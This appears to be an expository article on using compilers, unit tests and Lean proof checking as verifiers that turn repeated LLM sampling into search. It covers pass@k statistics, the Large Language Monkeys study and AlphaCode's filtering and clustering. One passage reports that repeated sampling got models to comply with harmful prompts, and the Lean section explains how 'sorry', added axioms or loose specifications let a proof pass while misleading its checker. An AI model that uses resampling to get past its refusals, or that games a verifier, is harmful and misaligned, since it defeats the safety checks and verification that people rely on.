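# Executable feedback as a verifier: how tests, compilers and proof checkers turn sampling into search

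## What an executable check is and how it turns sampling into search

Executable feedback is the information returned when a computer runs a language model's output. If the model writes a function, a test suite can call it and report which calls returned the expected value. If the model writes a proof in a formal language, a proof checker can accept it or point to the step that fails. Engineers use this feedback to build systems that sample many answers from the model, discard those that fail, and can give the model the error messages before it tries again.

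Asking a language model the same question many times is useful only because the answers vary. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software around the model draws one token at random using those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the more likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so the same question gives nearly the same answer each time. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) used that setting to keep its results reproducible. At higher temperatures, two runs can draw different tokens, and each difference affects the text that follows. If one program starts with a loop and another with a sort, they can end up using different algorithms.

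Each complete answer is an attempt, or sample. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in ten, a hundred attempts will contain about ten correct answers and ninety wrong ones that may look just as good. Many studies would count that problem as solved. But Emadi (2026) points out in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* that a user receives one answer, so the ten correct ones are useless to them unless the system can pick one out.

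Choosing among candidate answers requires a verifier, which is anything that takes a candidate and returns a verdict on it. A human reader or a second language model can be a verifier. An executable check is a verifier that works by running a program. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) says that language models can judge almost anything but make mistakes and are hard to control, while executable checks are reliable but limited in what they can judge. The model only produces text, so the harness runs the check. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as the software layer that surrounds a model with tools, isolated environments for running code, and channels for feedback.

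### What a compiler, a unit test and a proof checker return

A compiler takes the source text of a program and translates it into something a machine can run. On the way it checks the syntax and, in many languages, the types: it will refuse a program that passes a piece of text to a function that expects a number. When it refuses, it returns a list of errors, usually with line numbers. A pass means that the program is well formed, which is not much. A function called `median` that returns 0 for every list compiles without complaint. (Python, the language of the examples below, checks syntax before running a program but finds most type errors only during the run.)

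A unit test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the output that the test's author expects. Systems differ in how much of the result they report. The programming-contest site Codeforces can return just "Wrong answer on test 5". *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) explains that this verdict implies the program passed the first four tests. *RLEF* (2024), a study of models that learn from such feedback, gave its models more detail. For each failed test, they received the mismatched values, a trace of where the program crashed, or a note that it had run too long. They also received a list of the tests that had passed.

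According to *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), a pass guarantees only that no tested input triggered a bug. The program may still fail on untested inputs.

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. It takes a formal statement, which is a mathematical claim written in Lean's language, and checks a proposed proof written in the same language. People usually build a proof from tactics, which *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes as small programs that advance the proof one logical step at a time. The tactics produce a proof term, a data structure that holds the whole argument from axioms to conclusion. A small program called the kernel, whose only job is checking, then checks that term. According to Lean's introduction to its design, a bug in a tactic does not make the result unreliable, because the kernel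 still has to accept whatever the tactic produced. When a proof fails, Lean returns an error at the step that failed or a list of the goals that remain unproved.

A pass in Lean means that the kernel has accepted a proof of the exact statement given, under the definitions and axioms in the file and its imports. A pass can mislead if the author writes `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, in an earlier lemma the theorem depends on, or declares the difficult part as a new axiom. A command that lists every axiom behind a theorem exposes both. Lean's language reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in its "malicious" category, along with deliberate attempts to mislead, and for high-stakes cases it recommends a stricter tool called comparator. A person writes the statement in a separate trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel,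 and confirms that it proves the statement in that file. This still assumes that Lean's logic is sound, that the kernel, comparator and the sandbox work properly, and that the person wrote the statement they intended.

That last assumption can fail even on a very small problem. Suppose someone wants a proof that a program computes the median of a list, and writes the requirement as "at most half of the elements are smaller than the result, and at most half are larger". For the list [5, 6], the usual definition gives 5.5, but 6 also meets this requirement, because one of the two elements is smaller and none is larger. So does 5. A program that always returns the upper of the two middle elements is wrong by the usual definition, but Lean would correctly accept a proof that it meets the requirement as written. *Verified but Vacuous* reports a related problem with Dafny, a programming language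 with a built-in verifier. For one kind of input, Dafny took the expected outputs as assumptions and proved other properties, such as that the program terminates, but not the expected outputs themselves.

Compilers, tests and proof checkers therefore differ in what a pass establishes and for which inputs. Successful compilation shows only that the program is well formed, though this holds for every input. Passing tests shows that the program behaves as expected on a handful of inputs. A proof can establish how the program behaves on every input, provided that the formal statement captures the behaviour people want.

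### False positives and false negatives

A verifier can accept a wrong answer, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. Both errors occur in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 handwritten Python problems that OpenAI released to measure code generation. For each problem, the model sees a short description, usually with example tests, and hidden tests then check the program it writes.

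*Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* gives an example of a false positive in which GPT-3.5 wrote a program that goes wrong when the input x is 0, but passed every test because none used that input. False positives can also pass checks that compile a program, run it and compare its output. *More with Less* (2026) found 117 such false positives among 999 machine-translated scientific programs, though it identified them using a second check that relied on a language model.

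Problem 47 of HumanEval asks for the median of a list. In the copy that Hugging Face hosts, the description gives the median of [-10, 4, 6, 1000, 10, 20] as 15.0. The sorted list is [-10, 4, 6, 10, 20, 1000], so the median is the average of 6 and 10, which is 8.0, the value used in the hidden test. A correct program therefore fails this visible example, which is a false negative. A program that averages the wrong pair, one place too far to the right, gets (10 + 20) / 2 = 15.0 and passes both visible examples. A system that relied on those examples would discard the correct program and keep the incorrect one.

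Stricter checks produce false negatives too. Some type checkers reject programs that would run without errors, and a time limit can fail a correct but slow program. Whether these errors matter depends on how the system uses the result.

### Three uses of a verdict: the median example

Here is a faulty first draft of the median function:

```python
def median(numbers):
    s = sorted(numbers)
    return s[len(s) // 2]
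```

The draft sorts the list and returns the middle element. This is correct for lists of odd length, but for lists of even length it returns the upper of the two middle elements instead of their average. Of HumanEval's five hidden tests for this function, the draft passes the three with odd-length lists and fails the other two. One of the failing tests is `assert median([6, 5]) == 5.5`, for which the draft returns 6.

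One way to use this test is to filter finished attempts. The system draws, say, twenty complete programs and runs the test on each. It discards the draft above, along with any other program that omits the even case. Perhaps four programs pass, and the system returns one of them. The model gets no feedback about the failures. The filter also catches only the errors that the tests expose. If every test had used a list of odd length, the faulty draft would have passed along with the correct programs.

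**Guiding the next attempt.** The system can instead give the model its own draft, along with the report that `median([6, 5])` returned 6 where the test expected 5.5, and ask for a revision. The report contains a useful hint, since 5.5 lies halfway between the two inputs. A model that picks up on it might write:

```python
def median(numbers):
    s = sorted(numbers)
    mid = len(s) // 2
    if len(s) % 2 == 1:
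        return s[mid]
    return (s[mid - 1] + s[mid]) / 2
```

This version passes all five hidden tests. Revising a failed attempt like this is called repair. Some systems first have the model explain the failure in words. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) gives its models a handwritten example of such an explanation. The program in the example should return True when no two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold, but it returns False for 1, 2 and 3 with a threshold of 0.5. The explanation, which leads almost directly to the fix, is that the loop compares each number with itself and finds a distance of zero.

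A system can also use the verdict to decide when to stop. In *ExecCritic* (2026), a system for repairing software runs each revision against a model-written test that the repairing model cannot see. The repair ends as soon as a revision passes. A failure allows another revision, up to five, after which the system submits the latest version whether or not it has passed. The prompt includes a warning that the test may be incomplete, too specific or wrong. This seems sensible given the median example in HumanEval, where changing a correct program to return 15.0 would make it incorrect.

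**Pruning partial solutions.** A verdict can arrive before the answer is finished. Suppose the system builds the program branch by branch and has reached this point:

```python
def median(numbers):
    s = sorted(numbers)
    if len(s) % 2 == 0:
        return s[len(s) // 2]
    # odd case not written yet
```

The test on [6, 5] can already run, because a list of length two never reaches the missing part. The unfinished program returns 6 and fails. It will fail the same test whatever the model writes for the odd case, so the system can drop this beginning and every continuation of it. If the system would otherwise have tried thirty continuations, one test run makes all thirty unnecessary. The beginning of the corrected draft, which returns the average in the even branch, passes the test, so the system keeps it.

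Pruning needs a check that works on unfinished attempts, and ordinary tests often do not. A carelessly chosen partial check can do more damage than a careless filter. For example, a rule that the first line must leave the list sorted would catch some bad drafts, but it would also discard every correct program that finds the median without sorting. Lean is better suited to pruning because it can execute each tactic as soon as the model proposes it, although a tactic it accepts can still fail to lead to a proof. AlphaProof, the theorem prover that Hubert and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, relies on this step-by-step checking in its tree search.

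These uses combine freely: a system might prune while it writes, filter what it has finished, and repair the best of what failed.

### When sampling becomes search

Sampling becomes search at the point where the results of checks decide which candidates the system keeps or what it tries next. Write $x$ for the problem and $y_1, \dots, y_k$ for the attempts. In plain sampling the model draws every $y_i$ from the same distribution $p(y \mid x)$, and whoever chooses the answer to return does so without a verdict. Drawing a hundred programs and returning the first is sampling. Drawing a hundred, running the tests and returning one that passes is search of the simplest kind. When the system feeds results back, the draws themselves change, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, writes the step as

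$$y_{k+1} = \text{Refine}(x, y_k, \text{Feedback}(y_k)).$$

Under filtering, the fiftieth attempt is as likely to be correct as the first, because the checks only improve the choice of which attempt to return. If the model never handles even-length lists correctly, more attempts won't help. With feedback, the chance of success can rise with each attempt, or fall if the message is misleading. Attempts with feedback must also run one after another, whereas filtered attempts can run in parallel.

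Researchers draw the line between sampling and search in different places. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) lists search and rejection sampling (drawing until something passes) as separate techniques. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) uses "sampling-based search" to mean drawing candidates at random and keeping the one with the highest verification score, even though the scores come from the language model itself and never influence a later draw. The broader usage is useful because one word covers every process in which a verdict affects the result.

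The idea is much older than language models. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon argued in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976) that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. Program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from a specification, has long paired a generator with a test. The generator has often been a procedure that enumerates small programs, and language models now serve the same purpose.

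Newell and Simon also argued that no method can beat blind luck if solutions are scattered at random among the candidates. A better method needs a pattern in the space of candidates and a generator that can detect the pattern and act on it. Their example was the equation AX + B = CX + D. One can substitute numbers until one fits, or notice the unwanted CX on the right-hand side and subtract it from both sides. A language model makes use of many patterns before any check has run, since its first guesses at a median function already tend to sort the list. How much the check then adds depends on how much information it returns. A bare "fail" on [6, 5] rules out one draft, while a report that the draft returned 6 instead of 5.5 nearly reveals the correction.

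## How the chance of a correct attempt grows with the number of attempts

Filtering a batch of independent attempts can work only if at least one is correct. For a single problem, a short formula gives the chance that at least one is.

### One problem

Suppose the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success, the problem's coverage or pass@k, is

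$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p$ = 1%, ten attempts give a 9.6% chance of at least one success, a hundred give 63%, and five hundred give 99.3%. A hundred attempts produce one success on average, but some batches contain two or three and others contain none, so the chance is well below 100%. Each extra attempt multiplies the chance that all attempts fail by 0.99, so every further 69 attempts halve it. For small $p$, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail is close to $e^{-pk}$, so if $p$ is ten times smaller, the same chance of success takes about ten times as many attempts.

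*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports $p$, the chance that a single attempt is correct, for HumanEval problems given to Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. Codex wrote a correct program to add 1 to every number in a list on 90% of attempts, to sum the odd numbers in the even positions of a list on 17%, and to decode a string whose letters had been rotated in groups of three on only 0.5%. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ is correct is $1-(1-p)^n$, so ten attempts would solve the second problem 84% of the time and the third 5% of the time. A hundred attempts would raise the third to 39%.

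The formula assumes independent attempts with a fixed chance of success $p$. Repair breaks both conditions because each attempt depends on the last. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) excludes repair from its analysis for this reason.

### Estimating pass@k

Nobody knows $p$ in advance, so researchers draw $n$ attempts at a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and ask how often a random group of $k$ from those $n$ would include a success. The answer is

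$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

where the fraction is the share of groups that contain only failures. Averaging over problems gives the benchmark's pass@k. Chen and colleagues introduced this estimator with $n$ = 200 and $k$ up to 100.

If 2 of 200 attempts at a problem are correct, the chance that a random 100 of them include neither is (100/200) × (99/199), or 24.9%, so the estimate of pass@100 is 75.1%. Putting the observed rate of 1% into the first formula instead gives 63.4%. This method's estimates are too low on average, because an underestimate of $p$ raises the predicted chance of total failure by more than an equal overestimate lowers it.

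The estimator is undefined when $k$ is larger than $n$. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that success counts from $n$ attempts per problem do not determine pass@k for larger $k$, even with unlimited problems, so any other estimator would need extra assumptions. For example, if each problem gets one attempt and half the attempts succeed, every problem could have $p$ = 50%, or half the problems could have $p$ = 100% and the other half $p$ = 0%. A second attempt would raise coverage to 75% in the first case and leave it at 50% in the second.

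Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The best sampling temperature depends on the number of attempts, because pass@k counts a problem as solved if any one of the k attempts is correct. For a 679-million-parameter version of the model, the best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

### Why a benchmark improves more slowly than its problems

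Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, averages a 27% success rate per attempt on problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. If every problem had that rate, ten attempts at each would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculated 61% from the rates measured for each problem. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, and extra attempts at the easy ones add little. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that calculating this share from the average rate overstates it whenever problems differ in difficulty and each gets at least two attempts.

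An invented benchmark of four problems, each ten times harder than the one before, shows how the slow curve arises:

| Attempts | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 9.5% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

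The chance of solving a given problem at least once rises from low to nearly certain as the number of attempts grows about a hundredfold. The average across problems rises only 23 to 25 percentage points for each tenfold increase after the first, because the chance for one problem starts to rise just as the chance for the previous one nears certainty.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when this produces a power law, a curve on which the unsolved share falls in proportion to $k^{-b}$. Let $f(p)$ be the density of single-attempt success rates across the benchmark. The unsolved share after $k$ attempts is

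$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp.$$

For large $k$, only problems with tiny $p$ still contribute. If $f(p)$ behaves like $C p^{b-1}$ near zero, the integral approaches $C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$, where $\Gamma(b)$ is a constant that depends only on $b$. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives this by substituting $z = pk$, so that $(1-z/k)^k$ tends to $e^{-z}$ and a factor of $k^{-b}$ comes out of the integral.

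If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $b$ = 1 and the unsolved share after $k$ attempts is exactly $1/(k+1)$, or 9.1% after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. Halving the unsolved share takes about twice as many attempts. With $b$ = 1/2 it takes four times as many, and with $b$ = 1/4 it takes sixteen times as many.

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power-law curve implies this pile-up of very hard problems. They tested this explanation on Pythia, a family of small open models, attempting 128 MATH problems, and on repeated attempts to make several models comply with 159 harmful prompts. Success on individual problems and prompts improved exponentially, while most of the averages followed power laws. The exception was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which complied with every harmful prompt within the sampling budget. It had no tail of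 very hard prompts, and its average improved faster than any power law, which is good evidence that such a tail causes the power law.

It is less clear why so many benchmarks have such a tail. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that designers choose problems with a spread of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that form a neat curve. The power law describes a model together with a set of problems. For a single problem, the exponential still applies, though $p$ may be unknown.

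Forecasting is risky for the same reason. A curve fitted to a few attempts can match a component that fades quickly and miss the slower one that dominates later. Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1, to the success rates, and allocate more of their attempts to the hardest problems. Their forecasts were closer than those of earlier methods to the actual results of 10,000 attempts per problem, but they still depend on the tail having roughly the assumed shape.

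### Ten thousand attempts on five tasks

The largest early study of these curves was by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*. They used five tasks:

| Task | Problems | What counts as correct | Attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school word problems | 128 | The final answer matches the key | 10,000 |
| MATH | 128 | The final answer matches the key | 10,000 |
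| MiniF2F-MATH, formal statements in Lean | 130 | Lean accepts the proof | 10,000 |
| CodeContests, programming-contest problems | 140 | The program passes all tests | 10,000 |
| SWE-bench Lite, issues from GitHub repositories | 300 | The edited code passes the repository's tests | 250 |

Two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, attempted the first four tasks. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct attempted the fifth through an agent harness, where each attempt was a full session of reading and editing files. The attempts were independent, so the models received no results from earlier ones. In Lean, for example, the model wrote a whole proof of at most 200 tokens and received no error messages.

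Coverage rose on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best published single-attempt result at the time. On the Lean problems and on CodeContests, the smaller Llama model solved more problems with many attempts than GPT-4o did with one. Weak models often had the largest relative gains. Google's Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH.

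A lucky guess can pass a check on the final answer, so the last figure may include some. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the smaller Llama's correct GSM8K solutions and judged the reasoning sound in over 90% of them. They did not do the same for Pythia on MATH, where a much weaker model had 10,000 attempts at a short answer.

They summarised the curves with the law

$$\log c \approx a k^b,$$

where $c$ is coverage and $a$ and $b$ are negative numbers fitted for each model and task. A curve of this form drawn through the two SWE-bench figures has $a \approx -1.84$ and $b \approx -0.21$, and predicts 27% coverage at five attempts. The measured value was 29.6%. The law fitted the Lean results noticeably worse than most of the others. It also sends coverage towards 100% as $k$ grows, so it cannot be right in the long run for a benchmark that contains problems the model never solves.

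Several cheap attempts could also cost less than one expensive attempt. At 2024 prices, five attempts per issue with DeepSeek cost $10.80 for the whole benchmark and included a correct one for 29.6% of the issues. One attempt per issue with GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24.0%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%. For a fixed amount of computation, the 8-billion-parameter Llama beat the larger one on GSM8K, MATH and the Lean problems, but the larger one nearly always won on CodeContests.

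These comparisons overstate the benefit of repeated attempts in one respect, because the tests used to find a success among the 250 attempts on SWE-bench were the same tests that graded the benchmark. A developer with a newly reported bug usually has no such tests, since people tend to write them along with the fix. The 56% is therefore an upper limit on what a system could achieve by choosing among those attempts, whereas the earlier 43% came from systems that had to submit one answer. Emadi treats such access to an answer key as a recurring flaw in studies of how to allocate computation. CodeContests has the same problem with its hidden tests. Lean avoids it because, once someone has written the formal statement, the system can run the check that decides success any number of times.

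On the MATH benchmark, extra attempts helped little without a reliable way to recognise the right answer. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage for the smaller Llama rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Brown and colleagues also tried to pick one answer without the answer key, using a majority vote, the score of a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), and a vote weighted by those scores. The best method's accuracy rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range. With 10,000 attempts, the model produced a correct answer to nearly every problem, but the best method still picked a wrong one for more than half of them.

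### Faulty tests in the count

Brown and colleagues also audited the checks and found that 34 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite (11.3%) had flaky tests, which can pass a program on one run and fail it on another. On 30 of those problems, the benchmark's own reference solution sometimes failed. Two of the problems involved Python sets, which have no fixed order. The reference solutions sorted the elements, but some of the model's programs did not, and they passed only when the order happened to match what the test expected.

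Repeated sampling makes it more likely that a flaky test will accept a wrong program. If a wrong program passes on one run in fifty, 250 such programs will almost certainly include one that passes. Brown and colleagues guarded against this by running the flaky test suites 11 times and taking the majority result. Coverage followed the same trend when they removed the 34 problems with flaky tests, so flakiness does not explain the rise to 56%.

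CodeContests had the opposite fault, in that its tests rejected some correct programs. Of 122 problems that came with Python solutions listed as correct, 35 had at least one listed solution that failed the tests. Some problems allow several valid outputs, but the tests accept only one. Other tests were made by automatically changing existing inputs, which sometimes broke the problem's rules, for example by using zero where the description promises a positive number. To pass such tests, a correct program must also match an arbitrary choice, which lowers the measured $p$.

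An error in the answer key can make a problem look impossible. The larger Llama model failed one GSM8K problem 10,000 times. The problem asks for a man's average loss over three horse races, in which he lost $5, won $11 and lost $16.50. The correct answer is $3.50, but the key lists $3.

### Where more attempts add little or nothing

Coverage still grows with repeated attempts for current models. *CUA-SWE* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on software tasks for agents that operate a computer. On 29 game-development tasks, it solved 11 (37.9%) with one attempt, 17 (58.6%) within two and 18 (62.1%) within three. If each attempt at every task had a 37.9% chance of success, three attempts would have covered about 76%. The model solved ten of the 18 tasks on all three attempts, which again points to a mixture of easy and hard tasks, although 29 tasks are too few to show much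 about the shape of the curve. Three attempts are also too few to determine whether the model could solve the remaining 11 tasks with, say, ten attempts or not at all.

Some tasks are out of reach for any practical number of attempts. Pythia models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, solved no CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 attempts per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia was trained on too little code. Zero successes in 10,000 attempts at a problem make a $p$ above about 0.03% unlikely, but do not prove that $p$ is zero. If $p$ is one in a million, the chance of at least one correct answer in 10,000 attempts is about 1%.

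Attempts can also fail together because they share a mistake. If the model misreads a question in 999 draws out of 1,000, nearly every attempt will answer the wrong question. This is consistent with the independence assumption, because the misreading is part of what makes $p$ low and each draw still has the same small chance of avoiding it. Bay and Yearick tested the assumption with data from a small Llama model that attempted 500 MATH problems in five separate runs of 256 attempts each. After accounting for a problem's difficulty, they found a correlation between attempts of about 0.0007. Even so, the answers from 256 attempts at a typical problem were only about as diverse as thirteen equally common answers.

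Sampling again from the same model doesn't change $p$. A different prompt or a second model might raise it, but different models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B across the MATH problems. Mixing the two added 1.6 points of coverage, compared with about 5 if their failures had been unrelated. SWE-bench Verified, a human-reviewed set of 500 GitHub issues, has 26 issues that none of 175 submitted systems solved. Some of these may have faulty tests, like the horse-racing problem, so they may not all be evidence of a shared weakness.

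### Dividing a budget between attempts and checks

If the check is perfect and takes almost no compute, the system can stop at the first success. With a limit of $k$ attempts, it then makes $(1-(1-p)^k)/p$ attempts on average. For $p$ = 10% and a limit of 100, that is about ten attempts. A problem the system cannot solve uses all 100, so much of the budget goes to problems that are never solved. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, stopping at the first accepted program saved only 5% to 25% of the budget, because no model solved more than half of the problems.

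Real checks use resources and are sometimes wrong, so designers also have to decide how much checking to do. Iyengar compared fixed rules, such as always using the strongest model or always checking as much as possible, with plans based on a small pilot on problems with known answers. Across seven benchmarks, every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 percentage points short of the best choice in hindsight in some setting. One version of the pilot-based method stayed within 0.8 points of the best choice in every setting. The method requires problems with known answers that resemble the ones a team wants to solve.

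How strict a check should be depends on how many attempts there are. On SWE-bench Verified, a software agent making one attempt per issue succeeded 32.5% of the time without a check, but 25.1% of the time when a language model rejected every edit it rated below 50%. The model rejected some correct edits, and the agent had no second attempt. The pilot-based plan used no check for one attempt, a lenient check for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

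Repeating a fallible check helps only if its mistakes vary. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using nine judgements from language models instead of one raised success by 1.2 points with 4 attempts and by 4.8 points with 64. On a 500-problem set from MATH, it changed almost nothing, because a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judging models. More attempts produce more such answers, which limits success however many attempts are made.

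## Filtering and clustering programs by running them

Programming contests suit this kind of search because competitors can check their programs before submitting them, but less thoroughly than the judge will. A Codeforces problem comes with one or two example tests. The judge runs each submission on a larger set of hidden tests and deducts points for failed submissions. A system that has written a million programs must therefore choose a handful to submit without seeing the hidden tests.

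DeepMind's AlphaCode was the first system to solve competitive programming problems about as well as the median human contestant. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) limited it to ten submissions per problem, however many programs it wrote.

### From a million programs to ten

AlphaCode's models, the largest with 41 billion parameters, were trained on public GitHub code and then on human contest submissions. Each submission had labels for its programming language, the problem's difficulty rating and topic tags, and whether the program was correct. When AlphaCode generates programs for a new problem, it sets the language label to Python half the time and C++ the other half, picks the rating and tags at random, and always sets the correctness label to "correct". Many of the random tags must be wrong for the problem, but they lead the model to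 try different algorithms, and Li and colleagues found that they slightly improved the results.

AlphaCode then runs every program on the example tests and discards those that fail. On average, 0.73% of the largest model's programs passed, or about 7,300 in a million. At least one program passed for 92% of the 117 validation problems.

Filtering still leaves far too many programs to submit, and many of them are the same solution written in different ways. A second model, trained to predict test inputs from problem descriptions, therefore generates new inputs, but not the correct outputs. AlphaCode runs the remaining programs on these inputs and groups those with identical outputs into clusters. It submits one program from the largest cluster, one from the next largest, and so on, up to ten programs. If there are fewer than ten clusters, it goes back to the largest and submits another program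 from it. Some generated inputs break the problem's rules but can still be useful, because they only have to make different programs behave differently.

### An example of clustering by behaviour

One Codeforces problem, Backspace, gives two strings, s and t. Someone types s letter by letter, but may press Backspace in place of any letter. Backspace deletes the last letter still on the screen, or does nothing if the screen is empty. The program must say whether the person can end up with t. The example test has four cases:

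| s | t | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| ababa | ba | YES |
| ababa | bb | NO |
| aaa | aaaa | NO |
| aababa | ababa | YES |

Pressing Backspace instead of typing a letter of s skips that letter and deletes the last one typed, so letters disappear in pairs, except at the start, where there may be nothing to delete. A program based on the easy misreading that Backspace only skips a letter checks whether the letters of t appear in s in the right order. It wrongly answers YES to the second case, so the filter discards it.

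The six programs below pass all four cases. Program A uses the method of a solution that AlphaCode found, and the others are invented. The last three columns give their answers on three new inputs, written as s → t.

| Program | How it decides | abc → ac | abcd → ad | abc → a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Compares from the end, skipping two letters of s after each mismatch | NO | YES | YES |
| B | Same method as A, in C++ | NO | YES | YES |
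| C | Compares from the start, first dropping one letter of s if the lengths differ by an odd number, then skipping two after each mismatch | NO | YES | YES |
| D | Checks whether s ends with t | NO | NO | NO |
| E | Reverses both strings and checks whether s begins with t | NO | NO | NO |
| F | Checks that the letters of t appear in s in order and that both strings end in the same letter | YES | YES | NO |

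The groups are {A, B, C}, {D, E} and {F}. AlphaCode would submit a program from the first group, which is correct, without being given the right answers (NO, YES and YES). But the grouping depends on the inputs. With only the first input, A to E would form one group, and two of its five members would be wrong.

D passes the example test because s happens to end with t in both YES cases. A program that printed YES or NO at random would pass all four cases one time in sixteen.

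### Why agreement is evidence, and when it misleads

Correct programs must give the same output wherever a problem has a single right answer, while programs with different mistakes usually give different outputs. Li and colleagues suggest that this is why starting with the largest group worked best.

Clustering can work even when most programs are wrong. Suppose 4% of the programs that pass the filter are correct, and the other 96% show sixty kinds of wrong behaviour, none more common than 3%. With enough programs, and inputs that distinguish the behaviours, the correct group will be the largest. With ten submissions, the correct group only has to be among the ten largest.

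If the model makes one mistake more often than it writes a correct solution, more samples don't help, because they only bring the group sizes closer to how often the model writes each kind of program. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) found that group size didn't help select programs for the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). Submitting from the largest groups first scored 299.87 points out of 600, while submitting at random scored 300.10. They attribute this to the difficulty of the problems, for which the model rarely wrote a correct program. Their pipeline also removed only programs that failed to compile or gave no output. Unlike AlphaCode, it didn't filter on example tests, so more wrong programs may have remained to form large groups.

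If a problem accepts any of several answers, correct programs may print different ones and end up in separate groups. A wrong program can also land in a correct group if no generated input exposes its mistake, and a program that is too slow for the judge may be grouped with a fast one if the inputs are short. More inputs make the groups purer, but Samadi and colleagues found that they also produce more and smaller groups, which makes it harder to choose which groups to submit from.

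### What each stage contributed to AlphaCode

Without the filter, AlphaCode's success rate stayed flat as it drew more samples, because ten programs picked at random from a million are no better than ten picked from a thousand. With filtering, the 41-billion-parameter model solved 31.8% of the validation problems with a million samples per problem, and clustering raised this to 34.2%. On a separate test set, with 100,000 samples per problem, clustering raised the rate from 27.7% to 29.6%.

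Clustering raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score by 4.2 points with a million samples but did not raise it with a thousand. On average, only about six of the thousand programs passed the example tests, so there was often little left to choose between. The larger model followed this pattern less clearly, gaining 4.1 points on the validation set and 0.8 on the test set with a thousand samples.

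Even with both stages, a large gap remained between AlphaCode's success rate and its coverage, the rate it would reach by submitting every program. The gap looks much smaller in results that Li and colleagues cite for Codex on APPS, another problem set. With one program per problem, Codex solved 4.1% of the introductory problems. Choosing that program from a thousand with the help of the example tests raised the rate to 22.8%, and submitting all thousand raised it to 25.0%. But the APPS tests are lax. Of the passing programs that Li and colleagues examined, 60% were wrong, so the example tests may look like a good filter partly because the grading tests were hardly stricter. The filter also failed to help AlphaCode's 1-billion-parameter model on the same problems, where submitting five unfiltered programs solved 17.7% and submitting five chosen from a thousand solved 14.4%.

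AlphaCode's own validation figures also overstate its performance. Li and colleagues added tests to their dataset until only 4% of the accepted programs they examined gave wrong answers, but another 42% were too slow for a real contest.

They therefore also submitted AlphaCode's programs to Codeforces, for ten contests held in December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. AlphaCode placed in the top 54.3% on average, with results ranging from the top 21% to the top 74%. The contests were already over, so the ranking relies on simulated time penalties. With the smallest and largest possible penalties, the average would have been 48.4% and 77.2% respectively. Removing the limit of ten submissions improved the average ranking only to the top 48.8%, and took 28.8 submissions per solved problem instead of 2.4. Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, told Google DeepMind (2022) that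 AlphaCode had performed like "a promising new competitor".

### Variants of the method

CodeT, a method that Bei Chen, Fengji Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, also asks the model for the expected outputs. Some of these will be wrong, so CodeT scores programs and tests by how well they agree with each other. It groups programs that pass exactly the same generated tests, then scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass.

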